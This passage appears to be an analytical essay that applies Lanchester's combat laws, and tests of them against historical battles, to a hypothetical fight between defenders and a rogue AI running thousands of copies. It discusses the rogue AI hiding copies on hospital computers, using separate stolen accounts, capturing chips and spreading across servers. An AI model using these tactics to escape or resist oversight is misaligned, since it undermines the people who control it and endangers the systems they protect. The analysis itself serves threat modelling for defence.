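Slavík and Švígler study how best to divide a force among separate battles when the enemy's numbers in each are known. Under the square law, sending half the force needed to destroy an enemy destroys only 13% of it. A force therefore inflicts the most losses by sending enough fighters to win outright in some battles and none to the others, with at most one battle getting a number in between. Defenders can't easily follow this advice, because it would leave some hospitals with no protection and they don't know where the rogue AI's copies are.

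### The linear law

Numbers matter less when fighters can only meet one against one. Lanchester was thinking of ancient hand-to-hand combat, in which the larger side's extra fighters wait their turn. Each duel removes one fighter, and skill determines which side loses it, so doubling a side's numbers only doubles the number of duels it can lose before it runs out of fighters.

Firing blindly into an area gives the same result. The more targets there are in the area, the more likely each shot is to hit one. If a and d now stand for the chance per hour that one worker hits any given opponent, then

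defenders' losses per hour = a × A × D

rogue AI's losses per hour = d × D × A

Both d × D and a × A fall by a × d × A × D per hour, so this time the difference that stays constant is

d × D − a × A

Under Lanchester's linear law, strength is effectiveness times numbers. When the defenders have 100 times as many copies (R = 100), the rogue AI equals them in strength if its workers are 100 times as effective. If its workers are only equally effective, the defenders still win, but they lose 55,000 copies instead of the 275 they would lose under the square law.

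MacKay points out that a fight can follow something like the linear law even when everyone can aim. If one side has a hundred fighters for each opponent, most of them can't attack at once, while the smaller side has plenty of targets. In his version of the equations, the smaller side wins at least the early stages if it would clearly win under the linear law. The figure of 10,000 is therefore least reliable at the large ratios the defenders would rely on.

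### Tests on real battles

In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) tested the square law on the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. He had daily figures for American troops landed and lost, but he needed only the number of Japanese troops at the beginning and end. He found that the equations applied, and added that such tests would be more useful once they had been repeated often enough to draw general conclusions.

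Engel judged the fit by eye. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, Stymfal (2022) measured it with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. Engel's version of the square law scored 0.994 on the number of American troops in action each day. The best linear model scored 0.903, and the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.941.

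The square law's high score isn't strong evidence for it, because a wide range of other equations also scored above 0.99. High scores are also easier to reach here because the models already include the dates and sizes of the American reinforcements. The choice of law also changes the estimate of how effective each side's soldiers were. The square-law fit implies that each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, while the linear fit implies that they were equal. So a good fit can't establish how much of a victory came from numbers and how much from skill unless the right law is already known.

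Later tests used a more flexible equation that Bracken proposed in 1995:

losses per day = a constant × (own numbers)^q × (enemy numbers)^p

A side's strength then grows as its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. Bracken fitted the equation to part of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and concluded that the linear law described the fighting. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither law fitted.

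Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, fitted the three laws to the 1943 tank battle at Kursk as well as to the Ardennes. None of the laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others, and with suitable constants they gave much the same results. For the Ardennes, R² was only about 0.3. Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops fighting each day at Kursk and got an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that the fighting from Inchon to Seoul in the Korean War didn't fit a square law with constant effectiveness either.

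MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which suggests that p is 0.45 and q is 0.75. Strength would then grow as numbers to the power 0.7, so a side with a hundredfold lead in numbers would be only 25 times as strong. But the best values of p and q vary so much between battles that MacKay thinks the equation is of little use for predicting any particular battle.

He also offers a defence of the original laws. They describe a continuous mass fight, in which nobody can keep good records, while the battles with good records were mostly series of smaller engagements. That seems a fair reason not to discard the square law altogether, but it doesn't help the defenders much, because a contest over thousands of separate networks would also be a series of smaller engagements.

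### What each side can lose

In Lanchester's equations, losses are dead soldiers, but anyone with a model's file and a free chip can restart a deleted copy of the model within minutes. Losses of the things the rogue AI's copies depend on (chips, accounts, access to other people's networks, and secrecy) can last longer.

Losing chips is the closest match to losing soldiers. If the owners of hijacked servers shut down a tenth of the rogue AI's 1,000 chips, it runs about 5,500 fewer copies until it finds replacements. But each side can also capture the other's chips. *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense* (2016) models a contest in which attacker and defender take computers from each other, and each captured computer helps its new owner capture more. In the running example, if the rogue AI destroyed 1,000 of the defenders' 100,000 chips, R would fall only from 100 to 99. If it captured them and ran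 its own copies on them, R would fall to 49.5. The defenders gain little more from capturing the rogue AI's chips than from shutting them down, because it has so few.

Destroying chips that the other side wasn't using achieves nothing at first. Defenders whose reviewers can check the work of only 5,000 copies could lose 99% of their chips and still have more copies than they could use.

Defenders can cut off many copies of the rogue AI at once. If 10,000 copies use the same stolen password, changing it removes them all from the network, while a copy with its own password keeps its access. More copies therefore make the rogue AI's position safer only if they have different ways in. Secrecy is even more fragile, because defenders who recognise one trick can then find every place where the rogue AI used it.

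Atkinson, Kress and MacKay identify three further assumptions behind the square law: nobody wastes effort on targets already destroyed, both sides can use all their forces from the start, and the loser is wiped out. All three are doubtful in this contest. Defenders recheck machines that are already clean, and approval rules hold back most of their workers. A rogue AI may also survive what looks like total defeat if one copy of its file remains on a forgotten server.

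### Fighting an opponent that hides

S. J. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) covers a fight between regular troops and guerrillas. Kisi and Hirose (1966), in *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement*, describe the setting as an ambush, in which the guerrillas fire on troops in full view and the troops fire back blindly at the area where they think the guerrillas are. If the rogue AI is the hidden side,

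defenders' losses per hour = a × A

rogue AI's losses per hour = d × D × A

The quantity that stays constant is now

d × D² − 2 × a × A

Suppose 10 copies of the rogue AI are hiding on 10 of a hospital's 2,000 computers. Each defending worker checks one computer an hour, chosen at random, and removes any intruder it finds, so d is 1 in 2,000. Each hidden copy can knock out one defending worker an hour, for example by taking over the account it works from, so a is 1. To win, the defenders need D² to be more than 2 × 10 × 2,000, or 40,000, so they need more than 200 workers. If they knew which 10 computers to check, the ordinary square law would apply and they would need only 11 workers, about a twentieth as many.

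A lead in numbers helps less when there are more places to hide. A thousand workers outnumber the 10 hidden copies a hundred to one, but they win only if there are fewer than 50,000 computers to search. Beating a larger hidden force takes fewer workers per intruder, because a random check is more likely to find a copy. Against 100 hidden copies in the same hospital, the defenders need about 630 workers, or about six per intruder instead of 20.

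Deitchman concluded that guerrillas can defeat regulars who have more troops and better weapons overall. The regulars could still win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but he thought the high ratios of troops to guerrillas seen in successful campaigns would be very hard to reduce. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) applies the same reasoning to uprisings, where even a large force struggles against a small one scattered through the population. *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) describes later versions in which intelligence about the hidden side is decisive.

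Random checking is a pessimistic assumption for computer defence. Workers who share a list of checked machines will cover all 2,000 without repeating any, provided the intruder doesn't move to one they have already cleared. The intruder's attacks also leave traces that can help defenders decide where to look.

### Equations for cyber conflict

Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, joined Lanchester's equations to a standard model of epidemics. They consider a force that is losing units in physical combat while malware, or hostile software, spreads through its network. In the epidemic part, each unit is susceptible, infected or recovered:

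new infections per hour = spread rate × susceptible units × infected units

recoveries per hour = recovery rate × infected units

Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, explains that the malware in this model only makes infected units fight less effectively, and that units are destroyed in the physical battle. Yildiz also extends a simpler model by Schramm, in which a cyberattack reduces a whole force's effectiveness at once. In an example, two sides start with 1,000 units each, and Blue, the more effective side, is winning until an attack cuts its effectiveness by 90%. Blue still wins if it restores its systems soon enough, but loses if the disruption lasts 30% longer. The figures are invented, but they suggest that quick repair can matter as much as the size of a force.

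Both models treat computers as support for soldiers, as does *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (Draeger and Öttl, 2018). They leave out the work of finding flaws and the possibility that captured machines could become extra fighters. For a rogue AI, that possibility could matter most, because each infected server might run more of its copies, which could then infect more servers. If each infected server infects two others a day, the outbreak grows if servers stay infected for more than half a day on average, and shrinks if defenders clean them faster than that. This growth can compound much faster than anything in Lanchester's laws, but it slows as the rogue AI runs out of vulnerable servers.

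*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024) models a purely digital contest. Each side earns points by sending units into the other's network to reach valuable locations. Units carry "weapons", which can be anything from malware to a stolen account. When a defender neutralises a weapon, every unit using it has to leave and start again with another. The best strategy was to target only the valuable locations. Attacking the other side's detection tools or unused weapons wasted effort, because a side with two units does just as well with three weapons as with 50.

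Spey and Rogozinski acknowledge that this result comes partly from their scoring, since a side never loses points it has earned. They tested one part of the model against more than 1,200 recorded intrusions and found that their lengths roughly followed the predicted curve, with R² between 0.79 and 0.95. But the records cover only detected intrusions, and the researchers fitted separate curves for durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years. The test did not address their claim that attrition is a waste of effort.

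### From search to response

A search for a hidden intruder comes closest to the linear law. In Spey and Rogozinski's example, five tools each have about a 0.05% chance of detecting an intruder on any working day, and the intruder goes undetected for 440 working days on average. With 500 tools of the same quality, that would fall to about four days. Detection speeds up roughly in proportion to the number of tools because adding tools doesn't make each one more effective. Copies of one model would do worse than 500 such tools because they share blind spots.

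Once the defenders have found the intruder, the work can start to resemble the square law. Suppose the intruder controls 60 accounts, and 10 workers can each close six an hour. They finish in an hour, during which the intruder controls 30 accounts on average. Twenty workers would finish in half an hour, halving the harm. If the intruder had spread to 120 accounts before the 10 workers started, they would need two hours, and it would control 60 accounts on average. Controlling twice as many accounts for twice as long does four times the harm, so the harm grows with the square of the number of accounts the intruder holds when the workers start.

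This works only while there are more accounts to close than workers to close them, and while the workers can act without waiting for approval or for each other. If only 60 accounts are left, the defenders' sixty-first worker has nothing to do. A hundredfold lead is therefore most useful against an intruder that has spread widely, and much of it is wasted against one with a single foothold.

A race to find one flaw follows neither law, because the two sides' workers don't remove each other. If every worker on both sides is equally likely to find the flaw first, the rogue AI's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + R), or about 1% when R is 100. Over 70 such races, it has about a 50% chance of winning at least one. It would lose fighters in every defeat in Lanchester's battles, but it still has all 55,000 copies after losing a race.
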